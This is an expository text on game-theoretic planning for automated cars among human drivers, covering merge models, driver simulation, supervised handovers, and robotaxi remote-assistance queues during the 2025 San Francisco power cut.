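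Firm right-of-way rules do better than threats even in the simple game. If a rule gives each side priority half the time and both obey it, each loses half a second on average and nobody crashes. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each loses a whole second and they sometimes crash. But if a car brakes for people who break the rule, they still gain a second by breaking it, so someone else has to remove that incentive.

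Michieli and Badia proposed changing the law so that cyclists and pedestrians lose priority at crossings, with a fine for those who go anyway. Their payoffs for a cyclist and an automated car, with the cyclist's first, are:

| | Car goes | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyclist yields** | 18, 10 | 15, 4 |
| **Cyclist walks across** | −500, −400 | 0, 5 |
| **Cyclist rides across** | −600, −200 | 5, 5 |

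The only equilibrium is for the cyclist to yield and the car to go, but the fine alone doesn't produce it. In their original game, riding in front of a stopped automated car was worth 20 to the cyclist, and waiting while it stopped was worth 3. A fine of 15 reduces the 20 to 5, which is still more than 3. The result changes only because they also raised the value of waiting from 3 to 15, on the grounds that the law now requires waiting. Without that assumption, the fine would have to be above 17. They also assume that everyone who breaks the rule pays the fine.

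Most offenders would not be caught, but a modest fine could still deter them. If pushing in saves a pedestrian one second and she has a one in a thousand chance of being fined, the fine has to be worth more than about 17 minutes of her time. Automated cars already carry cameras that could supply the evidence. Whether cities should let a taxi company's fleet report people for crossing the road is a separate question, and taking priority away from pedestrians would make walking worse in order to make automated cars faster. Enforcement looks easier to justify against drivers who cut in when they already have a duty to wait. It should also apply to automated cars, which should wait for a stopped school bus, for example, even if people take advantage of that.

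Threats are easier to justify when a software agent uses them in a market. If the bicycle seller's agent takes another $10 off whenever a buyer hesitates, buyers will learn to hesitate. The agent can stop this by refusing to go below a fixed price and occasionally losing a sale, which doesn't injure anyone.

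## Mixed traffic: influencing human drivers and simulating them

A taxi that starts moving promptly when it has the right of way relies on other drivers to respond. In *mixed traffic*, where automated and human-driven vehicles share the road, a planner can account for that response and choose the car's movements partly for their effect on people. Engineers can rarely test this on real drivers first, so they also need simulated drivers that respond as people would.

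In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh writes that the industry usually treats human drivers as moving obstacles. The same assumption can make robots freeze in crowds. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) argue in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* that treating drivers this way is physically safe but makes the car defensive and hard to read.

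### One merge, step by step

Suppose that the taxi has to move into the next lane, where a driver is slightly behind it. It can merge ahead of her or wait and merge behind her. She can keep her speed or ease off. With invented payoffs, the taxi's first:

| | Driver keeps her speed | Driver eases off |
|---|---|---|
| **Taxi merges behind** | −4, 0 | −5, −1 |
| **Taxi merges ahead** | −50, −20 | −1, −2 |

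If the taxi's planner treats the driver as a moving obstacle, it predicts that she will keep her speed. It therefore scores merging ahead of her at −50, so the taxi waits and loses 4 points.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, instead plan the merge as a leader-follower game. Let *x* be the state of the road, *a* the car's planned actions and *h* the driver's. The planner first works out her best reply to each plan:

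*h*\*(*x*, *a*) = the *h* that maximises *R*(driver | *x*, *a*, *h*)

It then chooses the plan that is best for the car, given that reply:

*a*\* = the *a* that maximises *R*(car | *x*, *a*, *h*\*(*x*, *a*))

For the taxi, the calculation goes like this:

1. It measures both cars' positions, speeds and headings, and the edges of the lanes.
2. It takes a possible plan for the next few seconds, such as merging ahead.
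3. It predicts the driver's reply. If the taxi merges ahead, easing off costs her 2 points and keeping her speed costs her 20, so she eases off. If the taxi merges behind, she keeps her speed.
4. It scores each plan with the predicted reply. Merging ahead is now worth −1 and merging behind −4.
5. It carries out only the beginning of the better plan, then measures again and repeats the calculation. If it has drifted towards the line and she hasn't eased off, it can still drop back.

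The driver's reward has to come from data. Sadigh describes it as a weighted sum of features such as the distances between cars and the distances to the edges of the road. The researchers recorded people driving in a simulator and looked for the weights that best explained their driving, using the noisy-rational model of choice to allow for mistakes.

Some of the resulting behaviour looks like signalling, although nobody programmed any signals. Sadigh and colleagues report that their car backed up slightly at a junction to get the other driver to go first, and blocked two lanes to get another driver to move into the third. Their user study suggested that real people responded as intended.

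A car can sometimes decide whether to yield without predicting when another car will merge. In *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, Lin and Tian (2025) give an example in which a car scores 2 or 5 by yielding and 1 or 3 by accelerating, depending on when the other car merges. The car should yield in both cases because yielding always scores higher than accelerating would.

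The method has a more serious weakness when a forecast does matter, because it gives the taxi the first move and assumes that the driver will only react. But she may also be trying to influence the taxi, by closing the gap as soon as it drifts towards her. In the table, "taxi merges behind, driver keeps her speed" is also a Nash equilibrium, and a driver who commits to it first gets the outcome she prefers.

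### Testing a driver before relying on her

The taxi's plan also depends on the driver having seen the taxi. Suppose a distracted driver keeps her speed whatever the taxi does. If *d* is the chance that she is distracted, merging ahead is worth −1 − 49*d*, which is better than −4 only if *d* is below about 6%.

Say that the taxi puts the chance at 20%. It should wait, unless it can find out more cheaply. It could drift a little towards the line and watch her reaction, at a cost of half a point. If an attentive driver eases off 80% of the time and a distracted one 5% of the time (by coincidence), Bayes' rule gives:

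| Driver's reaction | Chance of this reaction | Chance she is distracted | Best plan | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eases off | 65% | 1.5% | Merge ahead | −1.75 |
| Keeps her speed | 35% | 54% | Merge behind | −4 |

The average is −2.54, or −3.04 after paying for the drift, which beats −4.

Sadigh and her co-authors build such tests into the car's reward:

reward = *H*(*b* now) − *H*(*b* after the move) + μ × (reward for the car's ordinary goals)

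Here *b* is the car's belief about what the driver is like, *H* is the entropy of that belief, a measure of uncertainty, and μ sets how much the ordinary goals matter. In the example, the entropy starts at 0.72 bits, then falls to 0.11 if she eases off or rises to 0.99 if she doesn't. The average, weighted by how likely each response is, is about 0.42. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* reports that the car estimated people's driving style and attention significantly better with active tests than by watching alone, and that the tests made the car more efficient.

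Only watching a driver can be misleading as well as slow. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) gives the example of a driver stuck behind an automated car, who a passive observer would conclude wants to travel at exactly that car's speed. In the paper's simulations, the automated car probes to find the driver's preferred speed. If that speed is above a cut-off, such as 23 metres per second, the car slows down to block the driver beside the widest gap in the next lane, and the driver soon changes lanes.

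Testing drivers this way shades into pressuring them. The entropy formula also rewards information whether or not the car needs it, so with a low μ the taxi might nudge drivers it did not plan to merge ahead of. Each nudge distracts the driver a little and may startle them. A designer could avoid unnecessary nudges by counting only information that might change the car's plan, as the calculation in points did.

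### Courtesy and the other driver's interests

The taxi in the example saves itself 3 points by merging ahead, and costs the driver 2. It took her interests into account only in order to predict her. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), which Dragan co-wrote, proposes adding a courtesy term to the car's objective that measures how much its behaviour raises the other driver's costs. One way to write it is

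*R*(car) − κ × max(0, driver's cost under this plan − driver's cost under a baseline),

where κ sets the price of inconveniencing her. If the baseline is that the taxi merges behind, merging ahead is worth −1 − 2κ. The taxi therefore waits once κ is above 1.5.

The baseline matters as much as κ. If the designer compares the plan with an empty road, the courtesy term counts any inconvenience the taxi's presence causes the driver. If the comparison is with the taxi carrying on as it was, the term counts only the inconvenience caused by the taxi's change in behavior. The paper also found that courtesy helps explain how people drive in a set of recordings from American roads, so the term may make a car's driving more typical as well as more considerate.

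A social-preference weight goes further. Wang, He and Li (2026), in *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, use an angle θ for how a vehicle balances its own delay against everyone's. The cost of an option is

cos θ × (own delay) + sin θ × (delay that one more vehicle choosing it adds for everyone).

At θ = 0° the vehicle is selfish and at 90° it is fully altruistic. Negative angles describe drivers who gain something from slowing others down. If the taxi applies the same idea to one driver, weighting her payoff by sin θ and its own by cos θ, it waits when tan θ is above 1.5, or θ is above about 56°. In this example, tan θ plays the same role as κ. The two approaches differ when the taxi could make the driver better off than the baseline. The courtesy term stops at zero, so it doesn't reward the taxi for doing this, while a positive θ can make the taxi slow down to let her out of a side street.

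A courteous taxi still has to give little weight to the interests of people who push in. Otherwise, they will exploit it as they exploit a car that always yields.

### Four ways to simulate a driver

Simulated drivers often follow fixed rules. The best-known rule is the Intelligent Driver Model, which the physicists Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. It sets a driver's acceleration from their speed *v* and the gap *s* to the vehicle ahead:

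acceleration = *A* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s*\*/*s*)²], with *s*\* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*AB*)).

*A* is the driver's maximum acceleration, *B* a comfortable rate of braking, *v*₀ the desired speed, *s*₀ the gap kept when stationary, *T* the following time and Δ*v* the speed at which the driver is closing on the vehicle ahead. Suppose a driver is travelling at 20 metres per second and wants to travel at 30, with *A* = 1 metre per second squared, *T* = 1.5 seconds and *s*₀ = 2 metres. If the vehicle ahead is travelling at her speed, she wants a gap of 32 metres. If a taxi merges ahead of her at that same speed and cuts the gap to 16 metres, she brakes at 3.2 metres per second squared.

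She does so every time and never speeds up to shut the taxi out. The basic model responds only to the vehicle ahead in the same lane, so she ignores the taxi until it has entered hers, and nudging has no effect on her. In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) accept that such rules capture the broad patterns of traffic, but say they reproduce the variety of individual drivers poorly.

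The way human drivers are simulated can reverse a result. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic*, simulated a junction without traffic lights, using drivers whose preferences they had estimated from data from a junction in Shanghai. Five of the six rival planning methods they tested did worse as the share of automated cars rose, whereas earlier research had usually found improvement. Fang and colleagues attribute the difference to the Intelligent Driver Model, which in most earlier simulations had effectively made the simulated human drivers take turns.

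Replayed recordings are realistic in a different way. Every simulated driver does exactly what a real one did, regardless of what the taxi does now. If the taxi merges ahead of a recorded driver, she drives into it, because nothing was there on the day of the recording. If she happened to brake for some other reason, the taxi gets its gap even if it handled the merge badly. A planner trained on replay learns to treat people as moving obstacles, because the recorded drivers never respond to it. Replay is still useful for testing whether a car notices people and predicts their paths, as long as the car's own behaviour wouldn't have changed those paths.

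Imitation produces drivers who can react. Rahmani and colleagues describe the simplest version, behaviour cloning, which takes *N* recorded pairs of a situation *s* and a human action *a* and adjusts a model π to make its average error small:

*L* = (1/*N*) Σ ℓ(π(*sᵢ*), *aᵢ*),

where ℓ measures how far the model's action is from the person's. A low error on recordings doesn't guarantee good driving. In a simulation, each action changes the next situation, so small mistakes add up. A heading error of half a degree at 20 metres per second moves a car sideways by about 90 centimetres in five seconds. It may then be somewhere that no driver in the recordings ever was, with nothing to imitate.

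Self-play avoids this by having copies of one model drive among each other at length and rewarding them for reaching their destinations without crashing. They become competent, but only with each other. In the narrow lane described earlier, copies that settle on pulling left will pass each other reliably but block a person who pulls right. Real conventions are subtler. For example, the copies might learn that the faster car has priority, or that a slight swerve means "after you".

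The results of Fang and colleagues illustrate why a driving method's success among copies of itself is weak evidence that it will work among human drivers. One method they compared, multi-agent path finding, crashed in 23% of trials when 37.5% of the vehicles were automated. When all the vehicles were automated, none of the methods crashed.

Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky, who are also among the authors of the Rahmani survey, proposed a remedy in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024). They first trained a model to imitate people from 30 minutes of imperfect driving demonstrations. They then used self-play, with a small penalty for departing from that model. In simplified form, each car maximises

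(reward for driving well) − μ × *D*(car's choices ‖ imitated human's choices),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of choices have the same probabilities. In the narrow lane, suppose that people pull right 95% of the time. Always pulling right has a divergence of about 0.05 from this and always pulling left about 3. Both conventions earn the same reward, so even a tiny μ tips the copies towards the human one. If a different convention were much more efficient, a small penalty might not be enough.

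The resulting cars reached their goals 93% of the time, left the road 3.5% of the time and collided 3% of the time, while staying close to recorded human driving. Cornelisse and Vinitsky also found considerable improvements in indirect measures of coordination with people, especially where vehicles interacted a lot. These results are good for simulated partners, since cars that only imitate people often crash when several share a scene. But a 3% collision rate in scenes lasting only seconds is far worse than a licensed driver's, and the experiment didn't test the cars alongside live people.

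### What changes as automated cars become common

Controlling one car can smooth the traffic around it. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern and colleagues, 2018) tested this with more than 20 cars on a circular track. When people drove all the cars, stop-and-go waves appeared without any obstacle, because each driver braked slightly harder than the one in front. When the researchers controlled one car's speed so that it drove steadily and let the gap ahead absorb the wave, the other cars drove more smoothly too. Total fuel use fell by up to about 40%.

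A single-lane ring is the ideal place to try this, since nobody can overtake the steady car or cut into the space it leaves. In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium of universities and carmakers sent 100 cars with modified cruise control into the morning traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, where drivers could do both. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), the team's later account, reports a trend towards 15 to 20% lower energy use around the controlled cars, estimated from roadside video. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than the ring, because traffic differs from one morning to the next and drivers who choose to stay behind a steady car may be calmer to begin with.

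The 2026 models predict less benefit from small numbers of automated cars. Wang, He and Li study a stretch of motorway where an entrance comes just before an exit. Drivers going straight on can stay in the lane that entering and exiting cars cross, or move over to avoid it. Left to themselves, too many move over. The automated cars in the model are altruistic, and a central controller directs them to stay or move to reduce everybody's total delay.

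Automated cars that stay in the lane don't reduce delay until there are many of them. Suppose 60 out of 100 drivers would have stayed in the lane anyway. If 20 automated cars now stay in it, the lane becomes less attractive to the others, and people move out until the total is back to 60. Delay starts to fall only when there are more than 60 automated cars, because no human drivers are then left in the lane to move out. In the paper's numerical example, delay stays flat until automated cars make up about 60% of the modelled traffic, and is lowest at about 70%. When drivers and automated cars have a mixture of social preferences, delay starts to fall at about 75% instead.

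This explains why one steady car was enough on the ring, while making half the traffic altruistic isn't enough at the ramp. Drivers behind a steady car have little choice but to drive steadily too, which reinforces its effect, but at the ramp human drivers' best response undoes what the altruistic cars do. When altruistic cars make up between 60% and 70% of traffic, their own delays also rise considerably, which would be hard to justify to their owners.

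The exact percentages deserve little weight. Wang, He and Li fitted their costs to simulated traffic, and say that the model suits free-flowing conditions better than queues, which limits its usefulness for studying a bottleneck. Results also differ in other settings. Sadigh reports that, in simulations of a network of parallel roads, average delay in the best outcome with altruistic cars was a quarter of that in the worst outcome with selfish ones. But that comparison also includes the difference between a good equilibrium and a bad one, so not all of the reduction is due to altruism.

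*The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (Song, 2026) simulates human drivers who exploit the caution of automated cars when changing lanes. The human driver leads and the automated car follows, which reverses the roles in Sadigh's leader-follower game. The driver knows that an automated car will brake for her and assumes that a person won't, so she accepts a gap of 12 metres in front of an automated car but needs about 23 metres in front of a person.

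Song then adds such cut-ins to a model that treats traffic as a fluid. If *m* is the share of automated cars, the chance that a human driver meets one is proportional to *m*(1 − *m*), which is 0.09 when a tenth of cars are automated and 0.25 when half are. Each cut-in forces a car to brake and disturbs the cars behind it. With half the cars automated, the road's capacity falls from about 1,400 to 1,300 vehicles an hour. Capacity is lowest when about 45% of cars are automated, and exceeds that of all-human traffic only above 85%. A queue also spreads backwards faster, reaching the start of the simulated road after 400 seconds instead of 600.

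These numbers probably overstate the damage. The traffic model uses a wider range of exploitable gaps (10 to 30 metres) than the driver simulation produced (12 to 23). At 15 vehicles per kilometre, a density that Song uses in one of the tests, about 24% of gaps fall into the wider range and 13% into the narrower one. The loss of capacity also depends on how long a cut-in disturbs traffic. Song assumes 20 seconds, and the loss shrinks to about 1% if it is only 5. On real roads, the median gap that drivers left when they cut in front of a Waymo was about a fifth smaller than in front of other cars, not half. (A median gap and a smallest acceptable gap are different things, so this is only a rough check.)

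The model also can't show whether people cut in because automated cars leave longer gaps. Song varies how small a gap drivers will accept, but the gaps themselves depend only on how dense the traffic is. A test would need to give the same car a short following distance on some days and a long one on others, and count the cut-ins. Song suggests that automated cars might close up to less than 12 metres where cut-ins are common. At the model's free-flow speed of 108 km/h, a car covers 12 metres in 0.4 seconds. The risk of a crash would give human drivers behind a car following that closely good reason to keep away from it, but a safety regulator wouldn't like that risk.

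### Two planners on real vehicles

Fang and colleagues try to remove the conflict between what suits each vehicle and what suits everybody. Each vehicle's utility has a part that depends only on its own action, such as progress and comfort, and a part for each pair of vehicles, which measures how far apart in time they reach the point where their paths cross. The system's utility adds up all the individual parts but counts each pair once:

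*S* = Σ (own part of *i*) + Σ (shared part of *i* and *j*, for each pair).

If one vehicle changes its action, *S* changes by exactly as much as that vehicle's own utility does. Game theorists call a game with this property a potential game. A set of actions that maximizes *S* is a Nash equilibrium, because any change that benefited the vehicle making it would also increase *S*.

For example, two cars might meet at a junction where each gains 3 by going and they share a loss of 10 if both go. The sum *S* is −4 if both go, 0 if both wait and 3 if only one goes. *S* is therefore highest when only one car goes, but it is the same whichever car that is, so the planner uses weights to break the tie. It gives more weight to vehicles that matter more to the conflict, and it keeps revising its estimate of how much each driver cares about their own progress. If one driver's gain from going counts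 as 4 instead of 3, the planner lets that driver go first.

Revising those estimates makes the junction safer. In one simulated run, a driver kept accelerating towards the junction, so the planner classified the driver as aggressive and slowed two automated cars to make way. Without the revision, the same run ended in a crash. But giving way to aggressive drivers also rewards impatience, and drivers who discovered this rule would have good reason to look aggressive.

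In simulation, Fang and colleagues compared their planner with six others, running 100 trials for each share of automated cars. The collision rates were:

| Planner | 37.5% automated | 62.5% | 87.5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential game | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Car-following rule | 5% | 4% | 6% | 0% |
| Search for a passing order | 5% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 9% | 7% | 3% | 0% |
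| Cooperative game | 9% | 18% | 9% | 0% |
| Temporal safety constraints | 21% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Multi-agent path finding | 23% | 19% | 5% | 0% |

The difference between 1% and 5% is only four crashes, but over all five mixed shares tested, the potential game had 2 crashes and the car-following rule had 21, which is hard to attribute to luck. The potential game also got every vehicle through within 40 seconds and without a crash in 93% of trials at the lowest share and 99% at the highest. The test may have favoured it, because the simulated people also chose their actions by playing a game, with preferences of the kind the planner tries to estimate. The planner also receives the exact position and speed of every vehicle within 80 metres, including the human-driven ones, which few cars on today's roads could supply.

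The field test was at a test site called Tongji Small Town. In the first run, two automated cars using a start-up's commercial planner met one experienced human driver at a junction. All three accelerated for 8 seconds, braked abruptly at about 10 seconds and stopped. The human driver soon left, but the automated cars stayed until their safety drivers took over, at about 24 and 35 seconds. In the second run, the potential-game planner got all the cars through the junction, even though the researchers had added three simulated human-driven cars.

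The two runs are not directly comparable, because only in the second did the human driver's car receive the planner's recommended speeds by radio. The driver was free to ignore them and at first considered accelerating, but then noticed the other vehicles and followed the advice. The second run therefore shows that the planner works on real vehicles, but not that it would have resolved the standoff in the first run.

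Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, need no recommendations and only one automated car. Their planner looks for a pair of paths, one for each vehicle, that form a Nash equilibrium. The word "generalized" means that each vehicle's permitted paths depend on the other's, since two cars can't occupy the same space. The planner scores every pair by

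*J* = Δ(car) + Δ(driver),

where each Δ is the most that vehicle could save by switching to another permitted path while the other vehicle kept to its own. *J* is zero at an equilibrium. A swarm of candidate pairs moves through the possibilities, drawn towards the best pairs found so far.

On a closed track at Versailles, a self-driving Renault Zoé and a human driver approached a junction from opposite directions, both turning left. In one run, the Zoé slowed to a steady 2 metres per second, let the driver clear the shared area and, without stopping, completed its turn after 9 seconds. In another, it went first while the driver was still some distance away. Computing an equilibrium between the two vehicles' strategies took less than 50 milliseconds on average, even with 160 strategies per vehicle.

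The method is fast enough for a real car, which was not obvious, because finding equilibria takes a lot of computation. But Naidja and colleagues did not compare it with any other planner, and a car that simply yielded to anyone close by might have handled both runs just as well. Their reported score of zero means only that neither party could gain by switching to one of the alternatives the computer sampled. The method also requires the driver to be playing the same equilibrium as the car. The planner assumes the driver has the same kind of cost function as the car, covering safety, comfort and travel time, which may not describe someone who is late for work.

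### Cars that change hands

All these traffic models and planners divide vehicles into automated and human-driven. A supervised car can be either, and can switch during a merge. Rahmani and colleagues cover human drivers at Level 0 and automated driving at Levels 4 and 5. They include Level 3 cars only while the system is driving, and leave out methods that model the transfer of control between the system and the person.

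Engineers can already simulate supervised cars as a third class alongside human-driven and fully autonomous ones. The European research project TransAID, for example, added a method for this to SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator. A simulated driver takes some time to respond to a takeover request and drives less well for a while afterwards, and the car brakes by itself if the response comes too late. Combining these simulations with planners that predict and influence other drivers is harder.

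The taxi should merge ahead only if the chance that the other car keeps its speed is below about 6%. Suppose that software fails to slow down 1% of the time, and a person who has just taken over fails 30% of the time. If 5% of supervised cars are in the middle of a handover, the chance that a supervised car keeps its speed is about 2.5%, and the taxi can merge. At the start of some roadworks, where perhaps 30% are handing over, the chance is almost 10%, and the taxi should wait. A planner can't learn this difference from simulations that include only fully human and fully automated cars.

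Handovers could also change the traffic results. If half the cars have an automated system and people use it 60% of the time, the effective share of automated cars is 30%, and that may drop sharply when rain starts. Many cars might then need a human to take over within the same few hundred metres, and slow down until one does. The altruistic cars at the ramp would lose their majority just as driving became harder.

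People steered the 100 cars on Interstate 24 while software controlled the speed, so the largest road test described here was a test of supervised vehicles. In Fang and colleagues' field test, safety drivers took over twice, 14 and 25 seconds after the cars had stopped. The researchers recorded both handovers as failures of the commercial planner, but any other driver waiting at the junction would also have experienced them as part of the traffic.

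## Waiting for a human supervisor

The safety drivers in Fang and colleagues' field test sat in the stalled cars and could take over at any time. A taxi with nobody in it has to send a *confirmation request* to someone elsewhere and wait for the answer. A confirmation request is a message in which an automated system asks a person to check a decision before acting on it. A shopping assistant sends one when it asks its user to approve a price.

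### From question to answer

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the remote staff who help their automated vehicles. According to Waymo's letter to the senator (2026), a request from one of its taxis goes roughly like this:

1. The car comes across something ambiguous and its software asks for help, sometimes even when it could confidently carry on without any.
2. The request waits until an agent with the right certification is free.
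3. The agent reviews the situation.
4. The agent sends back information or advice, such as a path around an obstacle, and returns to the pool.
5. The car's software compares the advice with current conditions on the road, then follows or rejects it.

Waymo's remote agents take seconds on average to answer a car's question, and the car usually resolves it before the answer arrives. The signal takes about 0.15 seconds one way from centres in the United States and 0.25 seconds from those in the Philippines. Senator Edward J. Markey's office treats this difference as a safety risk in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). It could be one if the agents steered the cars, but they only advise them. Queuing and review delay a car stopped at a junction far more than the signal does.

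What the car does while it waits matters most to the people around it. It might keep driving, pull over or stop where it is. Stopping is safe only if the people nearby can cope with a stationary car. A stationary car can't run anyone over, and in a parking space it bothers nobody, but in the middle of a junction it may block an ambulance.

The law professor Bryant Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that what a car does while it waits for a human supervisor should affect its level of autonomy. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe resting place, it belongs at Level 4. If it would "simply pause in an active lane of traffic" where a human driver would not, Level 3 is arguably more accurate. But Level 3 requires someone on board who can take over, and an empty taxi has no such person.

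### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage began in the early afternoon, peaked about two hours later and affected some 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they managed well for the first few hours.

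In some cases, however, a car asked remote staff to confirm that it should proceed, and waited at the junction until they answered. According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, these requests began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 p.m. Answers slowed, and some cars stayed where they were, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and began to park its cars or call them back to their depots. It resumed the next day.

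According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director later told city supervisors that the outage's scale, its length into the evening and the cars' caution at fully dark signals had together caused the difficulty. The surge also began at about sunset, which may have made the junctions harder to assess.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That figure counts stops, and one car could stop several times, though KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and some other accounts mention more than 1,500 stalled cars. Some stops had causes other than dark signals, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, the cars would have crossed more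 than four dark signals for each long stop.

In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the remaining 60 or so. But at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the county transport authority (SFCTA). They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times to report blocked roads, and were kept on hold for 53 minutes during one call.

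Experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo later described a backlog, which fits better with the view of Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety. In Fortune (2025), he called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure.

Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Suppose one taxi is waiting at a junction for a supervisor's answer, and another has stopped behind it with its own question. If the supervisor answers the rear car first, the answer is wasted because that car still can't move. By the time the road clears, the situation may have changed and the car may have to ask again. Smith suggests that handling the queue poorly can create delays that keep growing and are worse than a staff shortage alone would cause.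 Avoiding them may require somebody to free particular cars first, which is hard in a system that treats each car independently.

### How a queue gets out of hand

A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road, each asks for help once an hour, and each check takes an operator 30 seconds. The average number of busy operators is

1,000 × 30 / 3,600 ≈ 8.

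The company has 20 operators on duty. If the cars' requests are independent, it will need all 20 at once less than 0.1% of the time.

Then the power fails, and each moving car starts sending six requests an hour. Keeping up would take about 50 operators. The cars send 1.67 requests a second, but the 20 operators answer only 0.67, so the backlog grows by one request a second at first. After ten minutes, about 380 cars are standing still.

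The growth slows because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't ask another question. The backlog levels off when only 400 cars are still moving, since they produce just as many requests as the operators can answer. The result depends heavily on the number of operators:

| Operators on duty | Cars still moving | Cars stopped | Wait for an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 800 | 40 minutes |
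| 20 | 400 | 600 | 14½ minutes |
| 30 | 600 | 400 | 6 minutes |
| 40 | 800 | 200 | 2 minutes |
| 50 | About 950 | About 50 | Seconds |

Staffing based on averages works when requests are unrelated, because some cars are busy while others are quiet. It works even better for a large fleet. With ten times as many cars, the average number of busy operators rises tenfold, but its typical fluctuation rises only from about 3 operators to 9. A growing company can therefore keep fewer spare operators per car and still answer promptly on ordinary days. But a power cut makes all the cars in the area ask for help more often at the same time, so the fluctuations no longer cancel out, and having fewer spare operators per car leaves the company less able to cope.

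Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of the company's agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If as many were on duty in December and each check took 30 seconds, they could have answered 8,400 requests an hour, or about ten for each of the 829 cars. The cars may not have asked that often, even allowing for requests from other cities. Perhaps checks took much longer at chaotic junctions, only some agents had the right certification, or the system assigned requests badly, as Smith suspected. Outsiders can't tell which, because Waymo regards the rate of requests as a trade secret. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff step in.

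### Four ways to shorten the wait

A car can shorten its wait by asking earlier. If it sends its question 20 seconds before it reaches the junction and the answer takes 30 seconds, it stands still for only 10. This works well for ordinary delays but makes little difference to a wait of 14½ minutes. Asking early may even lengthen the queue, because the car will send some questions that it would have resolved itself on arrival.

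Agents send their supervisors fewer questions when they can act within preset limits. The shuttle company May Mobility told Markey in a letter that staff advise on or approve only choices that may take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out during a power cut, and its cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, product director Chinmay Jain told the hearing described by Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. In the example above, 20 operators could keep up if each car sent two questions an hour instead of six.

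Without the check, nobody catches the mistakes it would have caught. Waymo says it introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new, and it had already made its cars more assertive in other ways by the time of the power cut. The number of mistakes the checks prevented isn't public. A check can also introduce an error, as the remote worker's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin did, so removing one doesn't necessarily make a car less safe. Markey's office points out that the Austin case casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

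A fallback action covers cases where no answer comes. The lorry company Aurora says that if a lorry's request went unanswered, it would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. This is harder for a taxi that has already stopped at a dark junction, because clearing the junction may mean making the crossing it was waiting for someone to confirm. The taxi would do better to choose its fallback earlier, while it can still turn off or park before the junction, though there may be nowhere to park on a crowded street.

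When requests share a cause, coordination across the whole fleet looks most useful. The robotaxi company Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more people, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of available cars. In the example with 20 operators, the company could leave 420 cars in service and take the other 580 off the road. About 400 would still be moving at any time, just as in the worst of the jam, but hardly any would be standing in the street. (The 580 would still need somewhere to park.)

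A fast response matters because requests pile up quickly. In the example, the backlog reaches nearly two-thirds of its final size within ten minutes, while Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests surged. The company has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals, and it told the San Francisco hearing that it had created a kind of triage system. A good triage system would free the car at the front of a blocked lane first. It could also apply one answer to every car approaching the same junction, since 30 cars may all send requests to check whether the same light is dead.

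### Rules and further incidents in 2026

At a conference with the utilities commission on 9 January, Waymo declined to disclose the number of stops, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It disclosed the number three weeks later, but at the city's hearing in March it still would not say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

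California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April, and their emergency provisions start on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. Companies need communication links that respond to emergency crews within 30 seconds, and they must direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes when local officials declare one, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The rules also set standards for remote staff. Companies have to report when vehicles become immobilised, and the department can limit fleet size where safety requires it, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

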